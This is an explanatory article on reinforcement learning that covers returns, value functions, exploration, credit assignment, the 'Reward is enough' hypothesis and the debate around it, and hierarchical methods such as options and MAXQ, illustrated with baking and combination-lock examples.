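# Hierarchical goals and prior knowledge in reinforcement learning, and whether reward alone is enough

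## How learning from reward works, and why it is slow

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program learns by trial and error to collect reward. In supervised learning, the more familiar branch, people label examples with the right answer and the program learns to reproduce the labels. A reinforcement learner instead acts, receives a number that grades the result, and adjusts its behaviour to get higher numbers. Researchers have used the method to train programs that play Go and control robots and, since about 2022, to train language models, the text-generating programs behind chatbots.

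Learning from reward is very general but often very slow, so designers seldom use it on its own. They divide the task into parts for the program, or give the program knowledge it would otherwise have to discover. Researchers disagree about whether this practice counts against the idea that reward alone could produce intelligence.

### Agents, returns and values

The learner is called the agent, and whatever it interacts with is its environment. At each time step the environment is in some state. The agent takes an action, the environment moves to a new state, and the agent receives a reward, which is a single number. For a chess program, the state is the position on the board, the actions are the legal moves, and the natural reward is 1 for a win, −1 for a loss and 0 at every other moment. The agent's rule for choosing actions is its policy, which may be a simple table or a large neural network.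 One run of the task from start to finish is an episode.

An action that pays now can cost a great deal later, so the agent's target is the total reward still to come. This total is the return, and Murphy (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning*, writes it as

Gₜ = rₜ + γrₜ₊₁ + γ²rₜ₊₂ + …

The subscript t counts time steps, rₜ is the reward at step t, and Gₜ is the return from step t onwards. The discount factor γ (gamma) is a number between 0 and 1 that shrinks rewards more the further away they are. With γ at 0.99, a final reward of 1 is worth 0.86 to an agent that needs 15 steps to reach it and 0.84 to one that needs 17, so the agent gets a higher return by reaching it sooner. With γ at 0, only the next reward counts.

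Nobody can observe a return in advance, so many agents learn to predict it. A value function V assigns to each state s the return that the agent can expect, on average, if it starts there and follows its policy. Values obey a rule known as the Bellman equation:

V(s) = E[ r + γV(s′) ]

In this equation, r is the reward for the next step, s′ is the state the agent reaches, and E is an average over everything left to chance, including the agent's own choices if its policy is partly random. The value of a state is the average of the next reward plus the discounted value of the next state. For the best possible policy, the same equation holds with the best action in place of the average over actions.

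The equation lets an agent learn from single steps. In temporal difference learning, the agent compares its old estimate V(s) with r + γV(s′) after each step, and moves the estimate part of the way towards the second number. Murphy illustrates values with a corridor of three squares that has an exit at each end, only one of which gives a reward of 1. With γ at 0.9 and the best policy, the square beside the rewarded exit has a value of 1, the next one 0.9 and the furthest 0.81. An agent that has these numbers can reach the reward by moving towards the squares with higher values.

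Learning the estimates is the slow part. Suppose they all start at zero. The first time the agent reaches the rewarded exit, only the estimate for the last square changes. On the next trip, the change reaches the square before that, and so on backwards. In a corridor of a thousand squares, an agent that walked straight to the exit every time would need a thousand trips to change the estimate for its starting square, though some refinements of the method pass the information back faster. Until the agent first reaches the reward, no estimate changes, because the agent is comparing zero with zero. The corridor shows the two difficulties that make reinforcement learning slow, which are finding a reward and then working out what earned it.

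### Exploration: finding any reward at all

Suppose someone who has never seen bread made is alone in a kitchen with flour, yeast, water, salt and an oven. The only feedback is whether an edible loaf comes out at the end. This kind of reward is called sparse because it arrives rarely, and only when the whole task is done. If the job takes twelve decisions, and a guess has an even chance of being right at each, one attempt in 4,096 succeeds on average. With twenty-four decisions, it is one in about 17 million. An attempt that gets eleven out of twelve decisions right receives no reward, the same as an attempt that gets none right.

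Every agent has to balance exploration, which means trying actions to find out where they lead, against exploitation, which means taking the action that already looks best. A common method is to take the best-looking action most of the time and a random one now and then. Murphy notes that this can make an agent dither, and that repeating each random action for several steps is a simple fix that often works well. But baking a loaf of bread takes a long sequence of different actions in the right order, and occasional random deviations seldom produce such a sequence.

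In *Long-Horizon Language Model Reinforcement Learning via Progressive Point Matching*, Fu, Frans and colleagues (2026) calculated how the number of attempts needed for training grows with the number of steps in a task. They treat a task as n intermediate results that the agent must reach before the goal, each with probability p once the earlier ones it depends on are in place. If the only reward comes at the end, the signal-to-noise ratio of each training update shrinks in proportion to p^(n/2). Averaging over more attempts improves that ratio only as the square root of their number, so the number of attempts needed grows like 1/pⁿ. When p is one half, every additional step doubles that number, as in the kitchen example. In one simulated task, they needed over 12 million attempts to see a single success. Their experiments with language models showed the same pattern. In one, the model earned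 a reward only if it solved several separate arithmetic puzzles, and the number of attempts needed for training rose exponentially with the number of puzzles.

Language models only partly escape this problem, even though they start with a great deal of knowledge and their first guesses are far from random. *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models* (2026) locates the bottleneck in the starting model. If that model gives the right output a probability near zero, it may never produce the output, and then there is nothing to reinforce. Fu and colleagues encountered this with hard mathematics problems that their starting model almost never solved. Training on the correctness of the final answer made no progress.

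Two-player games are a large exception. A Go program that plays against a copy of itself always has an equal opponent, and because draws in Go are rare, nearly every game produces a winner and a reward, however weak both players are. *Decoupling Exploration and Policy Optimization* (2026) says that exploration is much harder outside self-play, and that many successes of reinforcement learning rest on richer feedback, such as expert demonstrations or people's judgements of which answer is better. That help matters when judging how much reinforcement learning can achieve from reward alone.

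### Credit assignment: working out what earned the reward

Suppose the loaf comes out flat. The cause may be the oven, the kneading or the yeast, and the baker can't tell which from the result alone. Credit assignment is the problem of working out which earlier actions were responsible for a reward or its absence. *A Survey of Temporal Credit Assignment in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Pignatelli, Ferret and colleagues, 2023) traces the problem to the computer scientist Marvin Minsky, who described it in 1961 as distributing the credit for a success among the many decisions behind it.

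Most methods give more credit to actions that came shortly before the outcome. This is often sensible, but if bread fails because of a mistake with the yeast two hours earlier, such a method would wrongly attribute the failure to the oven. Pignatelli and colleagues also object to the common habit of treating delayed and sparse rewards as the same thing. A delayed reward comes long after the action that caused it, though it may come very regularly. A reward is sparse when hardly any course of action leads to it. A task can have either problem without the other, but long tasks with a single reward at the end tend to have both.

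Failures of exploration and credit assignment are easy to confuse because in both cases the agent does not improve. The survey separates them with a standard test task, in which an agent must pick up a key in order to open a door later and collect the reward behind it. Exploration is the problem of completing the task for the first time, perhaps by luck, and then producing more successful runs. Credit assignment is the problem of learning from those runs, once they are in the agent's stored experience, that the key mattered. So if an agent has plenty of successes stored and still fails, the fault lies in credit assignment. How many successes are enough is an open question, but several widely used algorithms clearly need more than a handful. They struggle to learn from a few isolated successes and do markedly better when they replay those successes more often.

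In language models, the problem has grown as tasks have become longer. Zhang (2026), in *From Reasoning to Agentic*, reports that DeepSeek-R1, a model trained to reason at length, writes an average of about 23,000 tokens (words or fragments of words) for a problem from a hard mathematics competition. The simplest training methods give every one of those tokens the same credit, based on whether the final answer is right. This crude approach works tolerably for short answers but less well for agents that use tools over many turns. In one software-engineering test, the agents took about 64 turns and 131,000 tokens per task. If a wrong step at turn 3 makes such a task fail, equal credit penalizes the dozens of correct steps after it just as much as the mistake.

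### Sample efficiency, and what the designers can add

Sample efficiency measures how little experience an agent needs to reach a given level of performance. An agent that plays well after a thousand games is more sample-efficient than one that plays equally well after a million. Whether this matters depends on how hard experience is to collect. Twelve million attempts may be practical in a fast simulator, but a robot arm that makes one attempt a minute would need almost 23 years to complete them.

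The measure describes how fast the agent learns, not how good it eventually becomes. For small problems, where the agent can keep a separate estimate for every state and action, some methods are guaranteed to find the best policy as long as the agent keeps trying every action in every state. These guarantees weaken or disappear when a neural network replaces the table of estimates. Even where they hold, finding the best policy may take too long to be practical.

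An agent's objective, its starting knowledge and the signals it learns from can vary independently, though people often confuse them. Suppose two chess programs are both rewarded only for winning, but one begins with random moves and the other begins by imitating the games of masters. They have the same objective but very different starting knowledge. If the first program also practises predicting its opponent's next move, its objective is still to win, but it now learns something from every move, even in games it loses. Similarly, agents that build a model of their environment learn from each change of state, whether or not it brings a reward, and then use the model to collect more reward.

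To speed up learning, designers mostly add subgoals, prior knowledge, or both. Subgoals are intermediate states or results on the way to the final goal. A baker who first aims for a dough that rises can learn to make one without also having to get the oven right in the same attempt. Prior knowledge is any information the agent has before it begins learning from reward on the task, such as a recipe or what it learned from years of cooking other things. A small game in the textbook *Foundations of Computational Agents* shows how much difference such knowledge can make. The agent collects prizes, sometimes suffers damage, and can get repaired at one particular location. A person who knows what damage is can write a decent controller by hand. The learning agent starts out knowing only that there are 250 states and 4 actions, so visits to the repair location seem pointless until it stumbles on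 the connection between that location and damage. Subgoals can also come from prior knowledge. Fu and colleagues took intermediate results from a known solution and gave their model partial credit for reaching them, which led it to improve on the mathematics problems it had been unable to solve.

In 2021 Silver, Singh, Precup and Sutton hypothesized that reward is enough for intelligence. If an agent makes no progress until a person divides up its task or tells it part of the answer, some of the intelligence seems to have come from the person, which appears to conflict with the hypothesis. But if the help only makes learning faster, the agent might still have succeeded from reward alone.

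## What the claim that reward is enough says

Whether shortcuts count against the claim that reward is enough depends on what the claim is, and *Reward is enough* (Silver, Singh and colleagues, 2021) claims less than its title suggests. The paper makes a theoretical argument and reports no new experiments. All four authors worked at DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory. The paper proposes a hypothesis about what intelligence is for and a conjecture about how to build it. People often confuse both with Sutton's advice against building human knowledge into AI systems, and with a stricter programme that uses no human data at all. An agent can rely heavily on human help without contradicting the hypothesis, but the stricter programme rules out most such help.

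### The hypothesis

The hypothesis is that intelligence and the abilities that go with it "can be understood as subserving the maximisation of reward". On this view, an animal or a machine perceives, remembers, plans and communicates because doing so brings it more reward in its environment. Researchers had usually given each ability its own goal, such as labelling objects correctly for perception, parsing sentences or predicting words for language, and finding a stable strategy in a game with several players for social intelligence. Silver and colleagues propose that the single goal of maximising reward can account for all these abilities. Course slides from McGill University call the paper a thought experiment, which is a fair description of its method.

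The first example is a squirrel whose reward is a full stomach. To keep its hunger down, the squirrel has to recognize good nuts, handle them, choose where to bury them, remember the places, and bluff about them so that other animals don't steal the nuts. The squirrel needs no separate reward for memory or bluffing, since both help it eat. Silver and colleagues think this single reward explains the abilities better than separate goals do. If we treat vision as just the labelling of objects, we can describe how an animal tells a crocodile from a log, but we can't explain that it needs to because the crocodile may eat it.

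"Reward is enough" claims that abilities arise as by-products of pursuing rewards that don't specify them, and that many different rewards would lead to similar abilities. This is much stronger than the trivial claim that a designer can get almost any behaviour by rewarding exactly that behaviour, for instance by rewarding a program each time it identifies an object or produces a grammatical sentence. The paper gives the example of an agent that gets a reward of 1 every time it collects a round pebble. The agent needs to recognize pebbles, pick them up and find its way to beaches. To collect more, it may have to understand how tides move pebbles, use vehicles and persuade people to help. Eventually it may quarry and shape new pebbles, invent technology for collecting them or build a company to do it.

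Laid out in premises, the argument is:

1. An agent succeeds in its environment to the extent that it collects reward there.
2. In a rich environment, such as the natural world, no agent can collect the most reward possible without a wide range of abilities, including perception, memory, planning and skill in dealing with others.
3. Many different rewards, even very simple ones, make these demands.

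It follows that an agent that maximizes almost any reward in a rich environment will have the abilities. This step is nearly true by definition, because if collecting the most reward takes memory, an agent that collects the most reward must have memory. The argument therefore depends on the second and third premises, which are claims about the world. Silver and colleagues support them mainly with examples like the squirrel. They also point to agents that learned broad skills from simple rewards, such as AlphaZero, which mastered many aspects of Go from a reward for winning. They acknowledge that these agents' environments are far narrower than the ones animals face.

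The claim depends on agents maximizing reward, because collecting some reward can take little intelligence. Moss survives without a brain in the same rich world as people. An agent can collect a bucket of pebbles a day with good eyes and a beach, but collecting as many as possible would take a company. The paper also assumes that agents have limited memory and must act in real time, so a lion may attack while an animal is still deciding whether to run. An agent with a very small brain may need much less than general intelligence to collect the most reward it can. The argument therefore requires a capable agent as well as a demanding environment.

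Silver and colleagues also explain why they choose reward over other candidates. Prediction can help an agent understand what it observes, but prediction alone gives no basis for choosing an action. Evolution by natural selection fits their scheme because they can treat reproductive success as one possible reward. Imitating people could in principle reproduce every human ability, but they doubt that it could serve non-human goals or produce new behaviour.

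The hypothesis leaves open where an agent's abilities come from. "Reward is enough" calls it "agnostic to the nature of the agent", so a squirrel born knowing everything it would ever need would fit it as well as one that learned everything from hunger. When an agent fails to learn without help, the failure is therefore evidence mainly about the paper's second claim.

### The learning conjecture

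A designer who accepts the hypothesis still has to build an agent that maximizes reward. According to Silver and colleagues, the most general method is to let the agent learn to do this by trial and error. They conjecture that powerful reinforcement learning agents, placed in complex environments, will in practice develop sophisticated forms of intelligence. If they are right, this is a complete route to artificial general intelligence, a machine that can flexibly achieve many kinds of goals in different contexts.

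"Reward is enough" starts its argument from the variety of situations that a long-lived agent meets. An early human might be born in the Arctic and need to know about polar bears and building with ice, or in Africa and need to know about lions and building with mud. Later the same person might farm or hunt, go blind, or live through a war. No brain could hold the detailed knowledge for all these lives, and no designer could supply it, so the agent has to learn what its own life requires. The paper argues that if the agent can keep adjusting its behaviour to get more reward, it must eventually acquire any ability it repeatedly needs in its environment.

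The conjecture applies only if the agent can keep improving. To do that, it must be able to tell from experience which changes are improvements, and it often can't when reward is sparse. Silver and colleagues accept that one can construct environments in which learning fails. They offer the conjecture as a prediction about practice and do not try to prove it.

The claim is hard to test as a prediction, partly because it has no deadline. A good agent in the paper's sense is one that maximizes reward well, and it may use algorithms that nobody has discovered yet. When an experiment fails, a defender can always reply that the agent was not powerful enough or the environment not rich enough, which is one reason critics call the claim circular. The claim would be easier to assess if it specified an algorithm, an environment and an amount of experience.

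### The shortcuts the paper allows

Silver and colleagues accept most of the shortcuts that designers use, beginning with knowledge that an agent has from the start. A newborn gazelle, for example, may need to run from a lion before it has had any chance to learn about lions. In such environments, they write, a reward-maximizing agent will have innate knowledge, which comes from evolution in animals and from design in machines. They add that an agent can't learn this knowledge from experience, because by definition it comes before experience. They expect it to matter less in richer environments and longer lives. An agent can hold only so much of it, and useful prior knowledge is hard to construct.

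Evolution and design are very different sources of prior knowledge. The gazelle's knowledge arguably still came from reward, because natural selection favoured gazelles that ran. If an engineer programs a kitchen robot to treat knives as sharp, the knowledge came from the engineer, not from the robot's reward. The hypothesis allows both cases, since in both the knowledge helps the agent collect reward. But the robot example doesn't support reading "reward is enough" as a claim that reward will produce the knowledge.

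"Reward is enough" also allows an agent to pursue reward indirectly, through subgoals such as learning a good way to represent what it observes, predicting values, building a model of the environment and planning. These are jobs within a learning system, unlike the risen dough, which is a stage of the task. The paper also discusses subgoals that are stages of a task, such as foraging, fighting and fleeing. It argues that a rich environment will probably require an agent to achieve these, and that a designer doesn't need to list them. A footnote also allows the reward that an agent learns from to differ from the designer's real goal, provided that the designer chose that reward to serve the goal. That leaves room for reward shaping, which adds extra reward for signs of progress.

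The agent can learn from more than the reward number. It can use its own value estimates, which change even at steps without reward, and its predictions of what it will observe next. It can also learn by watching others, as a baby watches its mother. People may also provide the reward, through a thumbs-up, a questionnaire or a spoken comment. Silver and colleagues count everything outside the agent's decision-making as its environment, including its own body and any people nearby. On that definition, help from a teacher is part of the agent's experience, so an agent that learns from a teacher still fits their account.

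In a less noticed passage on sparse reward, "Reward is enough" says that an agent cannot learn from a long or endless stream of experience without intermediate feedback, and it treats such feedback as an essential part of the problem. The squirrel gets this feedback because its hunger rises and falls all day, but the baker alone in the kitchen does not. So the paper does not claim that a single reward at the end of a very long task would be enough to learn from.

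"Reward is enough" offers no theoretical guarantee of sample efficiency. It says that how fast and how fully abilities emerge will depend on the environment, the learning algorithm and the agent's inductive biases. An inductive bias is whatever makes a learner favour some solutions over others before it has seen any data. For example, engineers often design image-recognition networks to treat an object the same way wherever it appears in the picture, so the network doesn't have to learn to recognize it separately in every position. Slow learning without such help is therefore compatible with both of the paper's claims.

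Yet near the end of the paper, Silver and colleagues warn against making the problem too easy. They write that researchers have adopted simplifying assumptions because it is hard to learn efficiently in complex environments, and that these assumptions may only avoid problems that a machine with broad abilities will eventually have to solve. Suppose an engineer lets a kitchen robot assume that every plate is in its usual place. The robot learns faster because it skips the problem of finding plates in a cluttered room, which is a large part of working in a real kitchen. The gazelle's fear of lions is a different kind of shortcut because it is correct in the gazelle's world, and the gazelle still has to deal with everything else there.

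The paper gives no test for telling harmful shortcuts from harmless ones. A reasonable test is whether a shortcut remains correct and available once the agent leaves the laboratory. Some subgoals and some prior knowledge will pass this test and others will fail, so the warning isn't a rule against either.

### Whether reward can express every goal

An older claim of Sutton's, the reward hypothesis, has a confusingly similar name. It says that we can think of all goals and purposes as maximizing the expected total of one number that the agent receives, in the wording reproduced in lecture slides from McGill University (2022). It concerns which goals a designer can express as reward, while the 2021 hypothesis concerns which abilities an agent develops by pursuing any one such goal. "Reward is enough" warns in a footnote against confusing the two. Either could be true without the other. For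 example, an agent that collects pebbles might still become intelligent even if no reward could fully capture the goal of being a good friend.

Critics of the older claim have found goals that reward can't express under certain restrictions. In *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*, Abel and colleagues (2021) proved that some goals can't be expressed by any reward that depends only on the agent's current situation and what it does there. Suppose an agent passes through two rooms and chooses left or right in each, and its designer wants it to make the same choice both times, whichever that is. For left–left to earn more than left–right, the reward in the second room must be higher for going left, but for right–right to earn more than right–left, it must be higher for going right, and no reward of this kind can meet both conditions. The difficulty disappears if the reward for the second room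 can depend on the choice in the first, and Silver and colleagues define environments broadly enough to allow that.

*Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (Bowling et al., 2023) gives the conditions under which the claim holds. A person's preferences must satisfy the standard axioms of expected utility theory, one of which rules out preferring A to B, B to C and C to A. They must also satisfy a condition on how the person weighs outcomes at different times. Mathematics cannot establish whether all human purposes meet these conditions, because that depends on what people want.

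In *Scalar reward is not enough*, a reply to the 2021 paper, Vamplew and colleagues (2022) object to combining everything an agent should care about into one number. They would give the agent several rewards at once, such as one for cleanliness and another for safety. An agent that keeps them separate can adapt more easily when people change their priorities. Silver and colleagues had already noted that one number can represent a weighted combination of objectives, but someone has to choose the weights, and an agent trained on the combined number may have to learn again when they change. This is a good reason to prefer several rewards when building a machine for people to use, but a weaker objection to the hypothesis, which requires only that some rewards, including one for collecting pebbles, take intelligence to maximize.

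### "The Bitter Lesson" and the programme of using no human data

In his 2019 essay "The Bitter Lesson", Sutton argued that AI researchers had repeatedly built their own understanding of a problem into their programs. This helped for a while, but general methods that could use ever cheaper computing power eventually overtook the hand-built ones. In chess, programs that searched enormous numbers of positions beat those built around human strategic understanding. In speech recognition, statistical methods that learned from recordings beat systems based on knowledge of words and the vocal tract. As The Decoder's *The next leap in AI depends on agents that learn by doing* summarizes the essay, the biggest leaps came from machines with massive computing power and minimal built-in knowledge.

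Sutton advises building in general methods for making discoveries, chiefly search and learning, and leaving out what people have already discovered. He said that human knowledge usually helps in the short term, so an experiment in which built-in knowledge speeds up learning is not evidence against his essay, which is about what happens over decades. A better objection is that the essay relies on computation getting cheaper, but an agent can't always turn computation into experience. Faster chips do little to help a robot arm that can make only one attempt a minute, unless its designers also have a good simulator.

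It is also unclear how the advice applies to pretraining, in which a model learns to predict a large body of text or other data. Pretraining is a general method that improves with more computation, as Sutton recommends. But people wrote most of the text, so the model absorbs much of what people have discovered. A researcher could therefore cite the essay for or against language models.

The strict programme explicitly aims to build intelligence from reinforcement learning with no pretraining and no human data. The investment firm Sequoia Capital describes the company that Silver founded in those terms in *Partnering with Ineffable Intelligence*.

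A hypothetical example shows how these claims differ. Suppose engineers pretrain a kitchen robot on millions of videos of people cleaning, then train it with a reward for cleanliness, and it becomes excellent at cleaning. This result fits the reward-is-enough hypothesis, because the robot's abilities serve its reward. It only slightly supports the learning conjecture, because nobody knows whether the robot would have learned to clean as well without the videos. Anyone who regards pretraining as a general method will say that the engineers followed "The Bitter Lesson", but the strict programme does not allow their approach.

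Suppose another robot, with no human data, has learned very little after years of training. This would be a serious setback for the strict programme and would make the learning conjecture somewhat less likely. It would give no reason to doubt that perception and planning serve reward. Sutton could also reply that the computers were still too slow.

### The strong views today

Silver and Sutton both still argue for learning from experience, but their joint paper *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (2025) is milder than the strict programme. They predict that AI systems will come to learn mostly from data they generate themselves by acting and observing the results. They argue that most of the human data good enough to improve a strong system has already been used in training or soon will be, and that new theorems and technologies can't be in the data yet. The 2021 paper made a similar argument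 about learning from any fixed set of examples. A large record of squirrels collecting nuts, for example, is unlikely to show how to build a nut harvester.

The 2025 essay also criticises the use of human judgement as a reward. When an expert rates a system's answer before anyone has tried it, the system can't learn strategies that the expert undervalues. Silver and Sutton want rewards that measure consequences. An expert might reject an odd cake recipe on reading it, but the people who eat the cake can report whether it was good. Both rewards come from people, but only the second depends on how the cake turned out.

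Kahn (2026), in *Longtime Google DeepMind researcher David Silver leaves*, illustrates the problem with a move from 2016. In the second game of its match against the Go champion Lee Sedol, the program AlphaGo played a 37th move that expert commentators took for a mistake but that later proved key to winning the game. Human judges might well have trained the program not to play it. But AlphaGo had begun by imitating human games, so although the example supports basing reward on results rather than human opinions, it gives no reason to discard human data at the start.

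The essay's main example also starts from human work. AlphaProof, a DeepMind program that reached medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, began with about a hundred thousand formal proofs written by people. It then generated a hundred million more by interacting with a proof-checking system. Silver and Sutton suggest that a small amount of human data may enable a large amount of independent learning. They concede that earlier reinforcement learning agents, though successful in games and simulators, did not progress to open-ended real-world problems, and that training on human data gave AI systems a much wider range of abilities. They complain that the field then neglected methods by which agents could discover knowledge for themselves.

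The 2021 paper treated the choice of reward as unimportant for intelligence, so even a reward for collecting pebbles would do. In 2025 Silver and Sutton grant that an agent pursuing one fixed signal doesn't look like a general assistant that people can direct. They suggest having a neural network build a reward for each user from relevant measurements, such as heart rate and sleep for someone who wants to get fit, and adjust it according to how satisfied the user is.

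Silver went further at the Heidelberg Laureate Forum. According to Physics World, he said that giving a machine the knowledge people already have "doesn't really answer the deepest question for AI", which is how a machine can learn to solve problems for itself. This is a scientific reason for leaving out human data. It would hold even if human data produced better machines, because researchers would learn little from them about how a machine can learn for itself.

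Silver left DeepMind and became a director of Ineffable Intelligence, a London company, in January 2026. The company's description of itself, which Google Cloud (2026) published when the two companies announced a partnership, states the strict programme in its strongest form. Ineffable Intelligence aims to build a "superlearner" that discovers all knowledge from its own experience, from basic movement to intellectual breakthroughs, without relying on human data. It expects this system to rediscover language, science, mathematics and technology, and then go beyond them. The description mentions powerful reinforcement learning algorithms but doesn't specify an algorithm, an environment or a reward.

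Ineffable Intelligence raised $1.1 billion at a valuation of $5 billion in April 2026, according to Kahn (2026), in *Ineffable Intelligence adds six ‘cofounders’*. Sovereign AI (2026), a British government fund, has also invested. Ineffable's head of reinforcement learning, Junhyuk Oh, was among the first researchers to use AI to discover new reinforcement learning algorithms, and Kahn takes the appointment as a sign that the company will automate part of its own research. The company is evidence that some people take the strict programme seriously, but the announcements and press reports up to September 2026 cover money, computers and staff, and contain no experimental results that would show whether the programme works.

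Sequoia Capital's *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed* describes Oak Lab, which Sutton founded with a former student to build agents that learn continually from their own experience. The founders argue that the world is vastly more complex than any agent or simulator, so an agent must keep updating what it knows. This is close to the 2021 argument about the Arctic and Africa, and it gives an agent reason to keep learning throughout its life, whatever it knew at the start.

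A ban on human data is hard to apply to language. In the 2021 paper, an agent learns language because communicating with others brings reward, and the others may be people. Agents that never encounter people or their writings might invent a language among themselves, but it would not be English. To talk to us, a superlearner would have to learn from English speakers at some stage, through its training data or its environment, even if its designers gave it no human data at the start. Silver and Sutton note in a footnote that a dog learns entirely from experience, but that people are part of that experience.

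## Hierarchical goals: how they work and how much they speed up learning

In hierarchical reinforcement learning, an agent makes a few large decisions, and each one sets off a long run of small ones, much as a baker decides to knead without thinking about each hand movement. A flat agent chooses a primitive action, the smallest choice the environment offers, at every time step. When reward is sparse, the difficulty of finding it can grow exponentially with the number of decisions, so making fewer, larger ones often helps a great deal. However, flat agents can get much of the same benefit in other ways.

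### Options

The standard definition of these larger decisions comes from Sutton, Precup and Singh (1999), in *Between MDPs and semi-MDPs*. All three later co-wrote "Reward is enough". They call a reusable course of action an option, and give it three parts:

- an initiation set, which lists the states where the agent may start the option;
- a policy, which chooses actions while the option is running;
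- a termination condition, which gives the probability that the option stops in each state it reaches.

In their example of opening a door, the agent can start the option wherever there is a door. The policy reaches for the knob, grasps it and turns it, and the option stops once the door is open. The initiation set also saves work, because if a robot can start its docking routine only when it sees the charger, nobody has to work out what the routine should do in the rest of the building. A primitive action counts as an option that always lasts one step, so an agent can choose between turning its wrist and opening the door as it would between any two options.

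To choose well, the agent needs to know what each option leads to. For the best policy that uses a given set of options, the values obey a longer-range version of the Bellman equation:

V(s) = max over o of E[ r + γᵏV(s′) ]

Here o is any option available in state s, k is the number of steps it lasts, r is the discounted reward collected along the way, and s′ is the state where it stops. If γ is 0.9, an option that earns nothing for five steps and ends in a state worth 1 is worth 0.9⁵, or about 0.59. If every option lasts one step, k is always 1 and the equation becomes the ordinary one.

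The agent can learn these values much as a flat agent does. When an option stops, the agent moves its estimate part of the way towards r + γᵏV(s′). A single update carries information across the whole option. In a corridor of a thousand squares, an agent whose options each cover a hundred squares would need ten trips, instead of a thousand, to change the estimate for its starting square.

Sutton and colleagues demonstrated the effect on a grid of four rooms joined by narrow hallways. They wrote eight options by hand, each of which takes the agent from anywhere in one room to one of its two exits. When a program planned with primitive actions, accurate values spread outwards from the goal by one cell in each round of calculation. With the hallway options, they spread room by room, and if the goal was in a hallway, the program had a complete optimal plan after two rounds. Agents that learned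 by trial and error also reached the goal much sooner with the options, even in their first episode. The researchers could see the map and wrote the options to fit it, so the experiment measures how much good options speed up planning and learning, but not how hard they are to find.

An agent doesn't have to finish every option it starts. If a robot is walking to one hallway and estimates that another option has become more valuable, it can switch. Sutton and colleagues showed that interrupting options this way can produce better behaviour than following the original plan.

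### Managers, subtasks and rewards for milestones

The definition of an option doesn't specify how the agent learns the option's policy. *Why Does Hierarchy (Sometimes) Work So Well in Reinforcement Learning?* (Nachum, Tang and colleagues, 2019) compares two common designs. In its options design, the upper level picks one of several lower-level policies, all of which learn from the task's reward. In the manager-worker design, the upper level (the manager) sets a target state, such as a position two metres ahead, and the lower level (the worker) is a single policy that learns to reach whatever state the manager sets.

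The worker's reward depends on how close it gets to the named state, while the manager's reward comes from the task. When the task's reward is sparse, the worker can practise walking to places, with feedback at every step, long before the agent has completed the task. An options agent whose lower-level policies all depend on the task's reward has nothing to learn from until it finds some.

The two designs overlap. *Discovering Temporal Structure* (Klissarov, Bagaria and colleagues, 2025), a survey of the field, treats a goal as one way of labelling an option. "Go to the sink and stop there" has a policy and a stopping rule, so it fits the 1999 definition of an option whether or not a manager set it as a goal.

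In *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning with the MAXQ Value Function Decomposition* (Dietterich, 2000), the programmer writes a hierarchy of subtasks, like the subroutines of a computer program, and the agent learns how to carry out each one. Each subtask has a test for whether it is finished and a local reward for how well it ended. In the simplest form of the options method, by contrast, the programmer has to supply the complete policy for every option, which can be hard in a realistic problem.

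MAXQ gets its name from the way it splits up values. Suppose an agent in state s is working on task i and is considering subtask a. *A Tutorial on Bayesian Optimization of Expensive Cost Functions* (2010) gives the rule as

Q(i, s, a) = V(a, s) + C(i, s, a)

Q is the total value of the choice. V is the expected reward during the subtask, and C is the expected reward afterwards, from completing the rest of task i. For a baker, V might cover the effort of kneading and C everything from baking onwards. V doesn't depend on the larger task, so a baker who has learned V for kneading when making bread can reuse it when making pizza.

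Splitting a task into subtasks also lets the agent ignore details that don't matter to the current subtask. A robot's best route to the kitchen usually doesn't depend on what it is carrying, so the agent can ignore the cargo while learning to walk there, which leaves far fewer situations to learn about. Dietterich found that MAXQ learned much faster than a flat agent when its subtasks ignored irrelevant details. When they didn't, it did no better than another hierarchical method and sometimes did worse.

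The simplest use of subgoals is reward shaping, which involves no hierarchy. A flat agent that gets extra reward for risen dough still has one policy and chooses every primitive action separately. It may learn to make good dough as part of baking a loaf, but it has no separate dough-making skill to reuse in another recipe.

### A combination lock

In a combination lock task, an agent presses a red or a green button at each step. The lock opens after 20 correct presses in a row, and a wrong press sends the agent back to the start. An agent that presses at random gets all 20 right about once in 2²⁰ (1,048,576) tries.

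Suppose a person tells the agent that steps 5, 10, 15 and 20 are worth reaching, and the agent can recognize each one on arrival. Random pressing gets through five steps about once in 2⁵ = 32 tries. Once the agent has learned to reach step 5 reliably, it can search randomly from there and needs about 32 more tries to reach step 10. All four stages together take about 4 × 2⁵ = 128 tries. With subgoals, the exponent depends only on the length of one stage. A 40-step lock with eight such subgoals would take about 256 tries, compared with about a trillion without subgoals.

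Hierarchy has a large advantage here over random pressing, but random pressing is a weak competitor. A flat agent can beat hierarchy's 128 tries just by remembering its errors. If it presses red at step 7 and finds itself back at the start, the correct button at step 7 must be green. It therefore opens the lock after at most 20 failures, without being told which steps matter.

Memory works so well with this lock because the agent learns of each mistake immediately. If a second lock accepted all 20 presses before either opening or staying shut, a failed attempt would rule out only one of about a million combinations, and even an agent that never repeated a combination would need about half a million tries on average. If the second lock also clicked after the 5th, 10th and 15th presses whenever all the presses so far were right, an agent that understood the clicks would need at most 128 tries.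 A flat agent could also use the clicks if each one came with extra reward.

When a hierarchical agent beats a flat one in an experiment, the result depends heavily on how the flat agent explored and whether both agents had the same information.

### What a hierarchy can cost

An agent can have options in addition to its primitive actions or in place of them. If it keeps the primitive actions, it can still learn the best policy, because it can always ignore the options. As Sutton and colleagues note, an agent can ultimately do just as well with primitive actions alone, since an option only strings together choices that the agent could make one at a time. A hierarchy can still make a good policy much easier to find.

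Replacing the primitive actions shrinks the search further, but it may exclude the best policy. When Sutton and colleagues put the goal in the middle of a room, an agent with only the hallway options could reach it only by going back and forth between hallways until one of the grid's random slips carried it onto the goal. Klissarov and colleagues give the example of a robot with a ready-made skill for opening doors. The robot doesn't have to learn the motor control, but if a door sticks and needs an unusual push and jiggle, the skill may fail where a more flexible policy could have opened the door.

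Dietterich identified a less obvious way that an agent can miss the best policy, by optimizing each subtask without considering how its end affects the next. A policy is hierarchically optimal if it is the best that the hierarchy permits. It is recursively optimal if the agent does each subtask as well as possible, given how it does the smaller subtasks within it. MAXQ's learning algorithm guarantees only recursive optimality.

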